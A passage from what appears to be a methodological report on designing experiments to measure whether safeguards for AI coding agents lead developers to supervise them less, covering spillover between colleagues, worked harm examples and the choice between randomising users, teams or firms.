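| 25% | 1.5 points | 0.75 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 75% | 0.5 points | 0.75 points |

Anthropic's figure falls almost exactly where the models agree. A longer series would help, since growth that sped up before reaching 50% would favour copying as the explanation, but a product change or an influx of new users could produce the same curve. Anthropic also gives only one figure for all users, so we can't tell whether people with allow rules tend to work together.

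The company describes these rules as "manually created", which suggests that it did not count rules users received by cloning a repository. If so, the trend leaves out the shared file. It could include rules people pasted from a colleague, but it doesn't distinguish them from rules people wrote themselves.

### What is known about copied permissions

One developer can change a colleague's permissions in Claude Code by committing a file, because the tool is designed to work that way. Developers may also loosen their own permissions because they have seen colleagues do so, but none of these studies observed this. This inference is based on evidence that engineers tend to try agents when people around them use them, and on how easy it is to paste a rule. It is plausible but untested that engineers who try the same tool as their colleagues also supervise it as loosely.

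Before assigning anyone to a group, researchers can check the repository's history to see who added each rule to the shared file and when. They can't trace imitation this way, because personal files normally stay out of that history, and a copy of Ben's file would show which rules he has but not where he got them.

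## How spillover distorts a comparison between users

Researchers who can't tell where Ben got his habits can still calculate how much a given amount of copying would change their result. The firm wants the total effect, but an experiment inside the firm compares Ana, who has the safeguard, with Ben, who doesn't. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (Peng, Ye and Zheng, 2025) points out that this comparison counts only a person's own outcome as a result of their treatment. If Ana's safeguard also changes what Ben does, the change shows up in the control group, where it looks like part of the baseline.

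### Influence that grows with the share of treated colleagues

Let Y be the percentage of a user's sessions that run unattended, and suppose that it depends on the user's own safeguard and on how many colleagues have one:

**Y = a + bZ + gS**

Z is 1 if a user has the safeguard and 0 otherwise, and S is the share of that user's colleagues who have it. The average is a if nobody has the safeguard and a + b + g if everybody does, so the total effect is b + g.

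Suppose that a random half of the firm gets the safeguard. About half of Ana's colleagues and about half of Ben's then have it. The term gS is therefore nearly the same for both of them, and it disappears when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. The result is b, which is a correct estimate of the direct effect but does not include g.

The cancellation is slightly imperfect if researchers treat a fixed number of people. With d treated users in a firm of n, Ana has d − 1 treated colleagues, because she isn't her own colleague, while Ben has d. The difference between the groups is then

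b + g(d − 1)/(n − 1) − gd/(n − 1) = b − g/(n − 1)

Chen and Li (2024), in *Just Ramp-Up*, prove a more general version in which each user can influence every other user by a different amount. The correction matters only in small groups. If g is 20 points, the correction lowers the estimate by 5 points in a team of five. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a trial that compared workers in 66 firms, the smallest of which had 68 participants. In a group of that size, the correction would be 0.3 points for the same g.

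Researchers can remove even this error by tossing a separate coin to assign each user, because Ana's assignment is then unrelated to her colleagues' assignments. *Causal Identification under Interference* (Owusu and Avila Márquez, 2026) shows that when assignments are independent, a simple comparison gives an average direct effect, however strong the spillover is.

The error is much larger when assignments bunch together. Suppose that half the firms in a study give the safeguard to 80% of their users and the other half give it to 20%. If researchers pool all the users, the average treated user has 68% treated colleagues and the average control user has 32%. Comparing the two groups gives b + 0.36g, which is neither the direct effect nor the total effect. Owusu and Avila Márquez simulated a similar problem with data modelled on an Italian study of temporary-agency work, setting the true direct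 effect at 0.18. The average error was zero when workers took agency jobs independently, and 0.158 when a strong regional shock moved many of them at once.

A larger sample doesn't recover g. Chen and Li find that, when interference is of ordinary strength, random error shrinks as the number of users grows, but the error from spillover stays about the same size. Repeating the experiment with the same share of treated users barely helps either. Adding data to the control group from before the trial, when nobody had the safeguard, helps only partly. By Chen and Li's formula, a regression on each user's own assignment would then recover a third of g in a trial that treats half the users. If b is 10 points and g is 20, the estimate rises from 10 points to about 17, far below the total effect of 30.

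### Copying by the control group

Ben may simply adopt the habits that Ana developed after she got the safeguard. Let b again be the effect of the safeguard on its owner's habits, and suppose that a share c of the control users copy those habits in full. The treated average is a + b and the control average is a + cb, so the difference is

**(1 − c)b**

The total effect is still b, because if everybody had the safeguard, no control users would be left to do the copying. The comparison understates the total effect by the share of control users who have copied.

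Copying takes time, so c probably grows during a trial. If b is 10 points and c goes from 0 in the first month to 30% in the second and 60% in the third, the difference falls from 10 points to 7 and then to 4. An analyst who follows only the difference could conclude that the effect is wearing off as the novelty fades, even though every treated user is behaving exactly as they did in the first month.

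Plotting the two groups' averages separately helps distinguish a fading effect from copying. If the effect is fading, the treated group drifts back towards the control group, whereas with copying the control group moves towards the treated group. But a general trend can make the two hard to tell apart. If all developers are becoming more relaxed about their agents, the treated group's average can stay level while its response to the safeguard fades, and the control group's average will rise even without copying. Such a trend is quite likely, given how fast personal allow rules were spreading in June. To measure it, researchers would need a similar firm in which nobody has the safeguard.

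Control users' behavior can also shift when they aren't imitating treated users. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes an experiment in which Brennan and colleagues showed treated users of a large recommendation system more recently published content. The team assigned whole countries to each arm to limit friends' influence on each other. Control users still began to consume more recent content, although nobody had changed the algorithm that served them. Both algorithms were learning from the same pool of data, so the treated users' clicks influenced what the control users saw.

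One response is to drop the control users who had contact with treated users. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), a study of researchers who write with AI, repeats its analysis without the comparison authors who had links to an AI-assisted writer. The paper notes that authors with no such links are probably less well connected in general, so dropping the others also changes the kind of person in the comparison group. The same would be true in a software firm, where a developer who never works with anyone in the treated group may be new or maintain an isolated system.

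The formula (1 − c)b describes full copying of a single habit, and more complex contamination can have other results. In trials that recruit people together with their contacts, contamination can shrink the naive estimate of the direct effect, inflate it or reverse its sign, according to *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* (2026). The naive estimate of spillover, by contrast, moves towards zero as long as the spillover affects everyone in the same direction.

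### A policy change for everyone

Suppose an administrator reacts to the safeguard by loosening the rules for all staff, which adds h points to everyone's unattended share. The treated average is then a + b + h and the control average is a + h. The difference is b, but the total effect is b + h, so the comparison leaves out the entire effect of the policy change.

The result is the same if the administrator waits until after the rollout, because h is then in neither average. Copying shrinks the gap between the groups, which may prompt someone to investigate, but a policy that adds the same amount to both leaves the gap unchanged.

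Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, finds the same flaw in the debate about teenagers' mental health. In most trials, a few people give up social media for some weeks while their friends keep using it. But critics of social media are making a claim about mass adoption, which can affect even teenagers who never open an account, because it changes friendships, the wider culture and institutions. Felton argues that small effects in the trials are therefore weak evidence against large effects on a generation, though he still thinks the trials are useful for someone deciding whether to quit. Similarly, a developer who wants to switch on a classifier individually needs to know b, but the firm's security team needs to know b + h.

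### A worked example

The effect on harm is harder to predict than the effect on behaviour, because the safeguard changes the consequences of risk-taking as well as its amount. Take an invented firm in which 20% of sessions run unattended when nobody has the safeguard. A user's own safeguard adds 10 points, and colleagues' safeguards add up to 20 more:

**Unattended share = 20% + 10 points × Z + 20 points × S**

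Agents cause 1.0 harmful actions per 1,000 sessions when the user reviews their actions and 3.0 when the session is unattended. The safeguard halves both rates. The firm is large, so the correction for a fixed number of treated users is negligible.

Before anyone has the safeguard, harm per 1,000 sessions is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.4. The researchers then give the safeguard to half the users.

- A control user now has an unattended share of 30%, because half of that user's colleagues have the safeguard. Harm is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 3.0 = 1.6.
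- A treated user has an unattended share of 40%. Harm is half of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 3.0, which is 0.9.

The experiment therefore shows a reduction of 0.7. To calculate the offset share, the researchers take the control group's 1.6 as the harm without the safeguard (H₀). They halve it to get the 0.8 they would expect if behaviour had not changed (H\*). The offset share is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1.6 − 0.8), or 12.5%.

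Encouraged by this, the firm gives the safeguard to everyone. The unattended share rises to 50%, and harm is half of (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 3.0), or 1.0. The true reduction is 0.4, from 1.4 to 1.0. With unchanged behaviour, harm would have fallen to 0.7, so the firm's offset share is (1.0 − 0.7)/(1.4 − 0.7), or 43%.

The experiment overstated the reduction in harm by 0.3. Of this error, 0.2 comes from the control users, who followed their colleagues' example and took more risk without having the safeguard. This raised their harm from 1.4 to 1.6, and the researchers mistook 1.6 for the normal level. The other 0.1 comes from the treated users, who felt only half of their colleagues' influence during the experiment. Their harm rose from 0.9 to 1.0 once everyone had the safeguard.

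The experiment understates offsetting for the same reason. The unattended share rises by 30 percentage points when the whole firm adopts the safeguard, but the experiment's two groups differ by only 10. The other 20 points come from colleagues' influence. During the trial, half of that influence was present in both groups, so it did not add to the difference between them, and the other half had not yet appeared.

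The share of users who have the safeguard changes the answer too.

| Users with the safeguard | Harm without it | Harm with it | Reduction | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Half | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 12.5% |
| Almost all | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 11% |
| None compared with all | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 43% |

As the safeguard spreads, an experiment that compares users makes it look more protective and makes offsetting look smaller, because the remaining unprotected users keep taking more risk. According to *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026), a simple comparison estimates a direct effect averaged over the mixes of treated colleagues that the design produces. This equals the plain direct effect only if the effects of a user's own treatment and the colleagues' treatments add without interacting. The unattended share in the example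 meets that condition, so its difference is 10 points in every trial. Harm does not meet it, because the safeguard also halves the extra risk that colleagues inspire.

A very small trial gets the baseline right, since almost nobody in the control group has a treated colleague. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which covers field experiments at an online retailer, puts treated buyers at less than 3% of the platform's active shoppers, which is a good reason to expect little contamination. But a trial of that size in the invented firm would find an offset share of 14%, only a third of the true figure, because the treated users have almost no treated colleagues either.

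If colleagues influence each other more strongly, the experiment can show a reduction in harm when the safeguard actually increases it. Suppose colleagues add as much as 70 points instead of 20. Full adoption then leaves every session unattended, and harm rises from 1.4 to 1.5. In a trial with half the users treated, however, harm is 2.1 in the control group and 1.15 in the treated group, so the researchers would report a reduction of 0.95, which is larger than in the original example.

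Li and colleagues propose a check for wrong signs in comparisons of recommendation algorithms, which also works here. A company gives the version that looks better to a larger share of users and tracks the average outcome for all users. If the average gets worse, the comparison probably has the wrong sign. In the firm with strong influence, the check detects a problem because average harm rises from 1.4 to about 1.63 when half the users get the safeguard. Average harm then falls to 1.5 when everyone has it. A firm that began with half its staff treated and checked only this last step would see harm fall and wrongly conclude that the comparison had the right sign.

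Another approach is to put limits on the baseline instead of estimating it exactly. *Minimax-Optimal Static Estimators Under Interference* (2026) concludes that estimators that weight each outcome only by that user's own assignment are unsuitable once interference passes a certain strength. It suggests measuring the outcome under full adoption directly and using assumptions to limit the possible outcomes under no adoption. In the original example, the firm can observe the full-adoption figure of 1.0 after its rollout. If it assumes that colleagues' influence can only raise harm, the unknown baseline is at most 1.6, the trial's control figure. The true reduction is then at most 0.6 and the offset share at least 25%, which is still well below 43% but twice the experiment's figure. This approach also requires that nothing else changed between the trial and the rollout, such as the model behind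 the agent.

### When the error runs the other way

Spillover can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. Ben might hear that the classifier stopped Ana's agent from deleting a directory and start to read his own agent's commands more closely. Suppose a user's own safeguard still raises the unattended share by 10 points, while colleagues' safeguards lower it by up to 10. At full adoption the two effects cancel, so there is no offsetting. In a trial that treats half the users, the control group is safer than it would be without the trial, so the safeguard seems to achieve less than it does. The unattended share is also 10 points higher in the treated group than in the control group, which looks like offsetting.

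The safeguard itself may also spread, for example when a treated developer commits a sandbox to the team's shared settings file. If half the control users receive it that way and respond to it as treated users do, the measured reduction in harm is half the true one. An analyst who doesn't know that the control group is partly protected will attribute the smaller reduction to changed behaviour.

The comparison overstates offsetting most when users share what the agents can damage. If a safeguard stops Ana's agent from corrupting the team's database, Ben loses less work even though he has no safeguard. Suppose that nobody changes their behaviour and that half of the harm each user suffers comes from colleagues' agents. With half the users treated, harm is about 1.23 for control users and 0.88 for treated users. Researchers who halve the control figure to get H\* will calculate an offset share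 of 43%, although there has been no offsetting.

| What spreads | Reduction in the experiment | True reduction | Offset share in the experiment | True offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking (the worked example) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 12.5% | 43% |
| Caution | 0.55 | 0.7 | 15% | 0% |
| The safeguard, to half the control group | 0.3 | 0.6 | 45% | 14% |
| Protection of shared systems | 0.35 | 0.7 | 43% | 0% |

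Researchers can avoid the last error if they record each harmful action under the agent that took it instead of the person it harmed. Ana's safeguard then no longer improves Ben's figures. Identifying the agent is easy for a deleted file, which appears in the session's log, but much harder for a subtle bug that brings down a service two weeks later.

Nobody has measured which of these forms dominates among developers, and several could occur at once. In a firm where developers copy each other's risk-taking and also share a production database, the errors would partly cancel, so an experiment could come close to the right answer by luck.

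### Can a simple comparison still show that a safeguard works?

A firm may only want to know whether the safeguard helps at all. Johari, Li and colleagues (2025) defend the simple comparison for that purpose in *When Does Interference Matter?*. They model a marketplace such as a holiday-rental site, where customers arrive one by one and are less likely to book when fewer listings are free. The site randomly shows some customers a new feature. If the feature makes those customers book more, they take listings that customers without it might have booked, so the comparison exaggerates how many bookings the feature would add if everybody had it.

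Johari and colleagues call a treatment sign-consistent if it moves the chance of booking in the same direction however many listings are free. For such treatments, they show that the ordinary test produces false positives at the intended rate, usually 5%, in large samples. It also has more statistical power than a test based on an unbiased estimate. The simple estimate is larger than the true effect, which makes the effect easier to detect, and the variance of any unbiased estimate grows exponentially with the number of listings.

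The proof about false positives has two steps, and only the second carries over to agent safeguards. Johari and colleagues first show that a sign-consistent treatment can have a total effect of zero only if it does nothing in any situation. In that case both groups receive the same product, and they then show that the usual variance formula is correct on average, however users' outcomes are correlated. This second step doesn't depend on the marketplace. If a safeguard changes nothing for anybody, an experiment with independent assignments and many users should rarely find an effect, even though colleagues resemble each other, so a significant result is good evidence that the safeguard affected someone.

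The first step depends on how a marketplace works. Over time, bookings must equal departures, and a fuller site has more departures. A feature that makes every customer more willing to book makes the site fuller, so it must raise total bookings, even if scarcity shrinks the gain.

No such link exists between developers. If colleagues in the invented firm can add as much as 60 points to the unattended share, full adoption brings that share to 90% and harm to exactly 1.4, where it started, so the total effect is zero. Yet a user's own safeguard lowers that user's harm at every level of adoption, by 0.6 when no colleague has it and by 1.2 when all of them do. The safeguard's direct effect is sign-consistent, and anyone who runs a large enough experiment will almost always judge it a success.

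Johari and colleagues find the same failure in marketplaces when the treatment isn't sign-consistent. They construct a feature that raises bookings when the site is nearly empty and lowers them otherwise, so that its total effect is zero. The simple comparison's estimate converges to −0.009 instead, so the false positive rate approaches 100% as the sample grows.

The advantage in power seen in the marketplace applies here to harm but not to behaviour. In the worked example, the trial shows a reduction in harm of 0.7, which is easier to detect than the true 0.4. The groups' behaviour differs by only 10 points, which is harder to detect than the total effect of 30. The trial is therefore more likely to detect protection, and less likely to detect offsetting, than an unbiased one with equal precision. If people responded only to their colleagues and not to their own safeguard, an experiment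 of any size would find no change in behaviour, however much the unattended share rose after a full rollout.

When spillover biases a comparison, a more precise estimate can be more misleading. In simulations for *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026), statistical methods that reduce noise increased power when there was no interference. When interference was strong enough to reverse the sign of the estimate, the same methods made a statistically significant result in the wrong direction more likely.

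Different analyses of the same real experiment have also produced estimates with opposite signs. *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (2026) compares three analyses of two platform experiments. In one experiment, the basic comparison showed a small, statistically insignificant decrease in the main metric. The two methods that allow for interference both showed a significant increase, which for this metric meant the product had got worse. In the other experiment, the signs again differed, but no result was significant. The two methods that allow for interference could share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove them right, but a company that used only the basic comparison would have missed the warning.

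Johari and colleagues limit their defence to decisions about whether an effect exists. They write that removing the bias is essential when the size of the effect matters, as when a ride-sharing company weighs an incentive for drivers against its cost. In studies of offsetting, the size nearly always matters. Few people would be surprised that developers relax a little once a classifier is in place, but a firm deciding whether it can do without human review needs to know whether this cancels an eighth of the classifier's protection or nearly half.

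## Choosing between users, teams and organisations as the unit to randomise

Researchers can stop one user's habits from blurring a comparison with a colleague by giving the safeguard to both of them or to neither. This is called cluster randomisation, and the group assigned together could be a team, a firm or something in between. Larger groups contain more of the spillover but leave fewer units to compare, so a trial of 2,000 users in 20 firms is much less informative than the number of users might suggest.

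### What each unit contains

| Unit | Spread it contains | Spread it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User | None | Everything that passes between colleagues |
| Repository | Rules and instructions committed to that repository | Personal settings and habits, which follow a developer to other repositories |
| Team | Most imitation between close colleagues, and files that only this team uses | Other teams, shared repositories, the administrator's reactions |
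| Workspace | Changes that the workspace's administrator makes | Colleagues in the firm's other workspaces, company-wide mandates |
| Organisation | Everything that stays inside the firm | Templates from other firms, contractors, changes by the vendor |

A workspace here means a set of accounts that share one administrator and one set of managed settings. A small firm may have only one workspace, so that the workspace and the organisation are the same unit.

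Randomising by repository would be convenient because the shared settings file already applies to everyone who works on the code. But a developer who works on two repositories may end up in both arms of the trial, and will carry habits from one to the other. The shared file also can't turn on auto mode, so researchers could use it to assign a sandbox but not auto mode's classifier.

Teams are more promising, since one large firm may have dozens of them. But influence may reach beyond the people who work together every day. That would fit the adoption data from Microsoft, where use in the wider group under a second-level manager was the strongest predictor. Randomising by team also doesn't prevent spillover when an administrator sees fewer accidents and loosens the rules for all staff.

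Health researchers similarly have to choose whether to randomise hospitals or wards. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, recommend randomising at the lowest workable level. Randomising wards provides more units, but staff in one hospital may then encounter both treatments. Hemming and Taljaard also advise against cluster randomisation unless it is necessary, although they accept an interest in the total effect as a legitimate reason for it.

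### The case for randomising users anyway

Colleagues tend to behave alike even when they don't copy each other, because they share an administrator, a codebase and often a type of work. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) measures how alike they are. It is the share of an outcome's variance that lies between organisations rather than within them. An ICC of 0 means that firms differ no more than random groups of users would, and an ICC of 1 means that everyone in a firm behaves identically. If each organisation has m users, clustering multiplies the sample needed for a given precision by the design effect:

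**Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC**

With 100 users per organisation and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so 2,000 users in twenty organisations provide only as much information as about 336 independent users. Doubling the number of organisations would double this figure, while doubling the users in each organisation would raise it to just 365.

The ICC of 0.05 is an assumption. Most cluster trials have an ICC between 0.01 and 0.10, according to *Analysis of cluster randomised trials as though individually randomised in metaanalyses*. The ICC for unattended sessions could be much higher, because one administrator may lock a whole firm into Manual while another makes auto mode the default.

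Contamination makes a user-level trial more expensive too. If a share c of control users receive the safeguard's full effect, the measured effect shrinks to (1 − c) of its true size, and the trial needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many users to detect it. Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2021), in *Contamination*, compare this factor with the design effect to find the point at which clustering starts to save sample:

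**c > 1 − 1/√(design effect)**

For a design effect of 5.95, the threshold is about 59%. If contaminated control users pick up only half of the effect, the user-level trial needs the smaller sample even when all control users are contaminated.

Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, made this argument two decades earlier and put the threshold at about 30%. This isn't a general rule, because it corresponds to a design effect of about 2, as with an ICC of 0.01 and 100 people per cluster. One of his examples is a trial of counselling for people at high risk of heart disease. Individual randomisation would have needed 1,282 participants to detect a fall in smoking from 50% to 41%, but the trialists randomised clusters and needed 2,000. If they had randomised 2,000 people individually, they could have detected a fall of 7 points instead of 9, so they could still have detected a 9-point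 effect diluted by up to 20% contamination.

Hemming and colleagues apply their formula to a trial in Uganda that gave pregnant women misoprostol, a drug against heavy bleeding after birth, to take at home. The trial covered 2,466 women at six health facilities, which switched to the drug in stages. Randomising the women individually would have needed a smaller sample than this staged design unless more than about half of the control group obtained the drug. Hemming and colleagues think far fewer would have.

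Hemming and colleagues also object to clustering for a reason unrelated to sample size. When people join a trial after their clinic or school has learned its assignment, the assignment can influence who joins. In the counselling trial, nearly twice as many people joined the control group as the intervention group, and those in the intervention group smoked less to begin with. This kind of bias can push the estimate in either direction, whereas contamination of a control group by a new treatment only shrinks it. Hemming and colleagues would therefore accept a modest amount of contamination and report the result as a lower bound.

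Keogh-Brown, Bachmann and colleagues (2007), in *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, reached a similar view by simulation. They varied the timing and strength of contamination, and whether it depended on participants' starting point. Individual trials were more powerful than cluster trials in most situations, despite the contamination. For some combinations of these factors, cluster trials were at least as biased as individual ones.

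### Detecting an effect and getting its size right

A larger sample can restore the power that a user-level trial loses to contamination, but a study of offsetting has to measure the size of the effect accurately, and extra users don't help with that. At 59% contamination, a user-level trial with 5.95 times the usual sample has as much power as an uncontaminated trial of the usual size. But its estimate still centres on 41% of the true effect, and adding users only narrows the confidence interval around that figure.

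Hemming and colleagues write that they are not recommending that researchers tolerate as much contamination as the formula allows, and that randomising by cluster is the only feasible choice when both direct and indirect effects are of interest. A firm that wants to know the total effect of a safeguard is interested in both.

Their lower bound is also less reliable here than in medicine. A control patient who gets hold of the drug benefits from it, which makes the drug look less effective than it is. Copied risk-taking makes a safeguard look more protective than it is, as in the invented firm described earlier, while a sandbox that spreads through a shared file makes it look less protective. Researchers who don't know which kind of spillover dominates can't tell whether their estimate is too high or too low.

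Researchers can sometimes correct the estimate instead of changing the design. If 30% of control users received the safeguard, dividing the measured effect by 0.7 restores its size, provided that these users respond as treated users do. Keogh-Brown and colleagues found that a more careful version of this correction, the complier average causal effect, was less biased than the standard analysis. The correction could work for a sandbox that spreads through a repository, because the commit history records the change. It doesn't work for imitation, because imitation leaves no such record and a developer who supervises less without having the classifier has not received the treatment.

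### Comparing the total error

To choose a unit, researchers can combine random error and missed spillover in one figure:

**Total error = √(standard error² + missed spillover²)**

Suppose 20 organisations of 100 users take part, with half of the users in each arm. The researchers pick one session per user at random and record whether it ran unattended, as about 35% do. If they randomise users, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 percentage points. If they randomise organisations, it is about 5.2 points, because the design effect multiplies the variance by 5.95 and therefore the standard error by the square root of 5.95, or 2.44.

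In the invented firm, the safeguard raised the unattended share by 30 points, of which 20 came from colleagues' influence. A user-level trial misses those 20 points. Its estimate would typically be 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 14, which is narrow but excludes the true effect of 30. The clustered trial's interval would run from about 20 to 40. If no influence passes between firms, the total error is 20.1 points for the user-level trial and 5.2 for the clustered one.

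If colleagues' influence were only 2 points, the user-level trial would have the lower total error, at 2.9 points, while the other design's would still be 5.2. The two designs have the same total error when the missed spillover is about 4.7 points.

A higher ICC raises this threshold as well as the one for contamination.

| ICC | Design effect | Contamination needed before clustering saves sample | Standard error, clustered | Missed spillover at which total errors are equal |
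|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 29% | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 59% | 5.2 points | 4.7 points |
| 0.10 | 10.9 | 70% | 7.0 points | 6.7 points |
| 0.30 | 30.7 | 82% | 11.8 points | 11.6 points |

If the missed spillover is 20 points, clustering is the better design even with an ICC of 0.30, which administrators' locks might produce. But with a standard error of 11.8 points, the trial might fail to distinguish an effect of 30 points from a much smaller one.

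Clustering also becomes more accurate as the number of organisations grows. With 200 firms instead of 20, the clustered standard error falls to 1.6 points. A user-level trial in the same 200 firms has a total error of 2.1 points even if it misses just 2 points of spillover, so clustering is now more accurate in a case where it was less accurate with 20 firms. A vendor with thousands of business customers should therefore be much more willing to cluster than an academic team that has recruited 20 firms.

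Randomising teams may be a compromise between randomising users and randomising firms. If each firm has ten teams of ten, and teammates are more alike than colleagues in general, with an ICC of 0.10, the design effect is only 1.9 and the standard error is 2.9 points. If half of colleagues' influence crosses team boundaries, the trial misses 10 of the 20 points and its total error is 10.4, twice that of randomising firms. If only a tenth crosses, the total error is 3.6 and teams are the best of the three units. Randomising teams gives a smaller total error than randomising firms as long as less than about a fifth of the influence comes from outside the team. An administrator's reaction to the trial comes entirely from outside the team, so any sizeable policy change by the administrator would rule teams out.

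### A published rule for when to cluster

Viviano, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Causal clustering*, derive a rule from the same trade-off. They assume that a person's outcome depends on that person's own treatment and on the share of direct contacts who are treated. Let φ be the largest change that contacts' treatment can cause, and let b be the average share of a person's contacts who belong to a different cluster. The worst-case bias is then φ × b. When researchers randomise users individually, every contact is in a different cluster, so b is 1 and the trial can miss the whole of φ. With K clusters of equal size, clustering has the smaller worst-case error if

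**φ² ≥ ψ / (K × (1 − b²))**

where ψ depends on the range of the outcome and equals 4 for a yes-or-no outcome. More clusters lower the threshold, and clusters that cut through many relationships raise it. With 100 clusters and half of people's contacts outside their own cluster, φ has to be at least 23 percentage points. Using data on all of Facebook's users, where researchers can form a huge number of clusters, Viviano and colleagues find that a spillover of 0.3 points is enough.

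For 20 organisations that contain all of the spillover, the rule gives a threshold of about 45 points, nearly ten times the 4.7 calculated above. Even the invented firm's 20 points would not justify clustering under this rule. The threshold is higher because Viviano and colleagues guard against the worst possible variance, including the case where everyone in a firm behaves identically. Their basic estimator also doesn't adjust for chance differences in the size of the two arms. They allow researchers to subtract a prediction from each outcome, and using 50% as the prediction for everyone would lower the threshold to about 22 points.

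When researchers have usage logs from the firms, the smaller threshold seems the better guide, because they can estimate the ICC instead of assuming the worst case. Viviano and colleagues also designed their approximation for small spillovers, such as those in online advertising, so it may be inaccurate for an effect as large as 20 points. But without logs, their result is a useful warning that 20 organisations is a small number and that an ICC of 0.05 may be optimistic.

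### What trials of the two kinds have found in health research

If contamination were a serious problem, trials that randomise individuals should find smaller effects than trials of the same treatment that randomise clusters. Several reviews have checked this, with mixed results.

Trials of hip protectors, padded garments meant to prevent fractures in older people, show the clearest difference between randomising groups and randomising individuals. *Methodological bias in cluster randomised trials* (Hahn, Puffer and colleagues, 2005) compared 14 of these trials. All five cluster trials showed a large benefit, while the individual trials ranged from benefit to harm and gave little sign of an effect overall. Contamination, in which control participants also use the protectors, could produce this pattern, but Hahn and colleagues note that very few control participants in one large individual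 trial had bought them. Among other explanations, they suggest that protectors work better when a whole nursing home adopts them and its staff become more alert to falls. They also suspect poor recruitment, because the proportion of people included after randomisation differed by 30% between the arms of the largest cluster trial.

A far larger comparison, *Intervention effect estimates in cluster randomized versus individually randomized trials* (Leyrat, Caille and colleagues, 2019), found no such pattern across 121 meta-analyses that combined both kinds of trial, 1,458 trials in all. For yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratio from cluster trials divided by the one from individual trials averaged 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.08), so the two designs agreed closely. For continuous outcomes, individual trials found effects 0.13 standard deviations larger, whereas contamination would make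 them smaller. After adjustment for trial size, the difference was 0.06 and no longer statistically significant.

These averages are weak evidence about treatments that spread easily. Leyrat and colleagues selected meta-analyses because they contained both individually randomised and cluster-randomised trials, whether or not anyone expected contamination, and trialists often choose clusters for practical reasons. A drug that patients can't pass on should give the same result under either design, and if many of the comparisons are like this, a difference in the few where treatment spreads could be lost in the average.

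In *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, Magill, Knight and colleagues (2019) reviewed 234 trials that discussed contamination in complex mental health treatments, such as talking therapies, where spread is more plausible. Only 23 trials measured contamination as a yes or no. In the median trial of those 23, 13% of the control group had received the treatment, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 5% to 33%. At 13%, a trial that randomises individuals needs about 1.3 times the usual sample, a far smaller increase than most cluster designs require.

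Four of the trials randomised some people individually and others in clusters, which allows a fairer comparison of the two methods because the treatment and setting are the same. The effect was smaller under individual randomisation for 8 of 21 outcomes, with one tie. If contamination had been the main influence, we would expect a smaller effect for most of the outcomes. Magill and colleagues offer three possible reasons: clustering may have failed to prevent contamination, people may have exaggerated its threat, or the cluster trials may have had their own biases of about the same size.

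One of the four trials shows how clustering can fail. It tested a package of sleep advice for new parents, which included using a bassinet. In the control groups, 72% of participants randomised individually and 62% of those randomised in clusters reported using one. Presumably, many parents would buy a bassinet regardless of the trial. Likewise, a control firm can turn on auto mode itself, and since September 2026 most firms get it by default.

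These trials are a reason to be cautious about clustering for its own sake, but they are a weak guide to how much spillover to expect from agent safeguards, because they mostly concern control participants who received the treatment itself. They rarely involve anything like an administrator who changes the rules for both arms, or a colleague who copies the risk-taking without the protection.

### A procedure for choosing the unit

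1. **State the decision.** For one developer's choice, the direct effect is enough, and researchers can randomise users. For a firm's rollout, they need the total effect and should continue with the steps below.
2. **Find the smallest unit that contains the main routes of spread.** A team may do if developers mostly copy their closest colleagues. If the administrator is likely to react to the safeguard, the unit has to be at least the workspace.
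3. **Estimate both kinds of error.** Logs from before the trial can provide the ICC for each unit. For the spillover that each unit would miss, researchers should write down a low and a high figure, since a single guess will look more certain than it is.
4. **Compare total errors at both figures.** If the same unit wins each time, use it. If not, the larger unit is usually safer, because its random error appears in the confidence interval, while missed spillover does not.
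5. **If there are too few organisations to cluster, randomise users and report a direct effect.** The result will still be useful to individual developers, but nobody should use it to decide whether a whole firm can do without human review.

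## Running an experiment on whole organisations

Software companies already randomise their business customers when they test new features. Microsoft's *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work* describes tests that assign whole tenants, or groups of users who need the same experience, such as everyone in one company or school. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (Ba, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains how LinkedIn assigns whole contracts, each with "seats" for the people who use the product. Both papers concern ordinary product features. No published experiment appears to have randomised organisations to an agent safeguard and measured supervision, although vendors may have run some privately.

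### Who belongs to which organisation

A vendor's account list rarely matches the organisations researchers want to study. One firm may hold several contracts or workspaces, some accounts have no organisation recorded, and many listed organisations consist of one person. Before randomising, researchers should merge workspaces that belong to the same firm, since colleagues can influence each other across them. One-person organisations can't be used to measure spillover between colleagues.

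Some users belong to several organisations, such as a contractor who works for a treated firm in the morning and a control firm in the afternoon. Microsoft's checklist includes the question of whether to exclude such users' sessions from the analysis. Excluding them makes the measurements cleaner, but the contractor still carries files and habits between the two firms. It seems best to leave these sessions out of the main comparison and record which organisations each contractor connects. If two firms share many staff, researchers can assign them as one unit.

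Hemming and Taljaard advise recruiting participants before randomising clusters. In an agent trial, this means fixing the list of users before anyone knows the assignments. People who join later may have joined because of the safeguard, so researchers should analyse them separately.

### Balancing the arms

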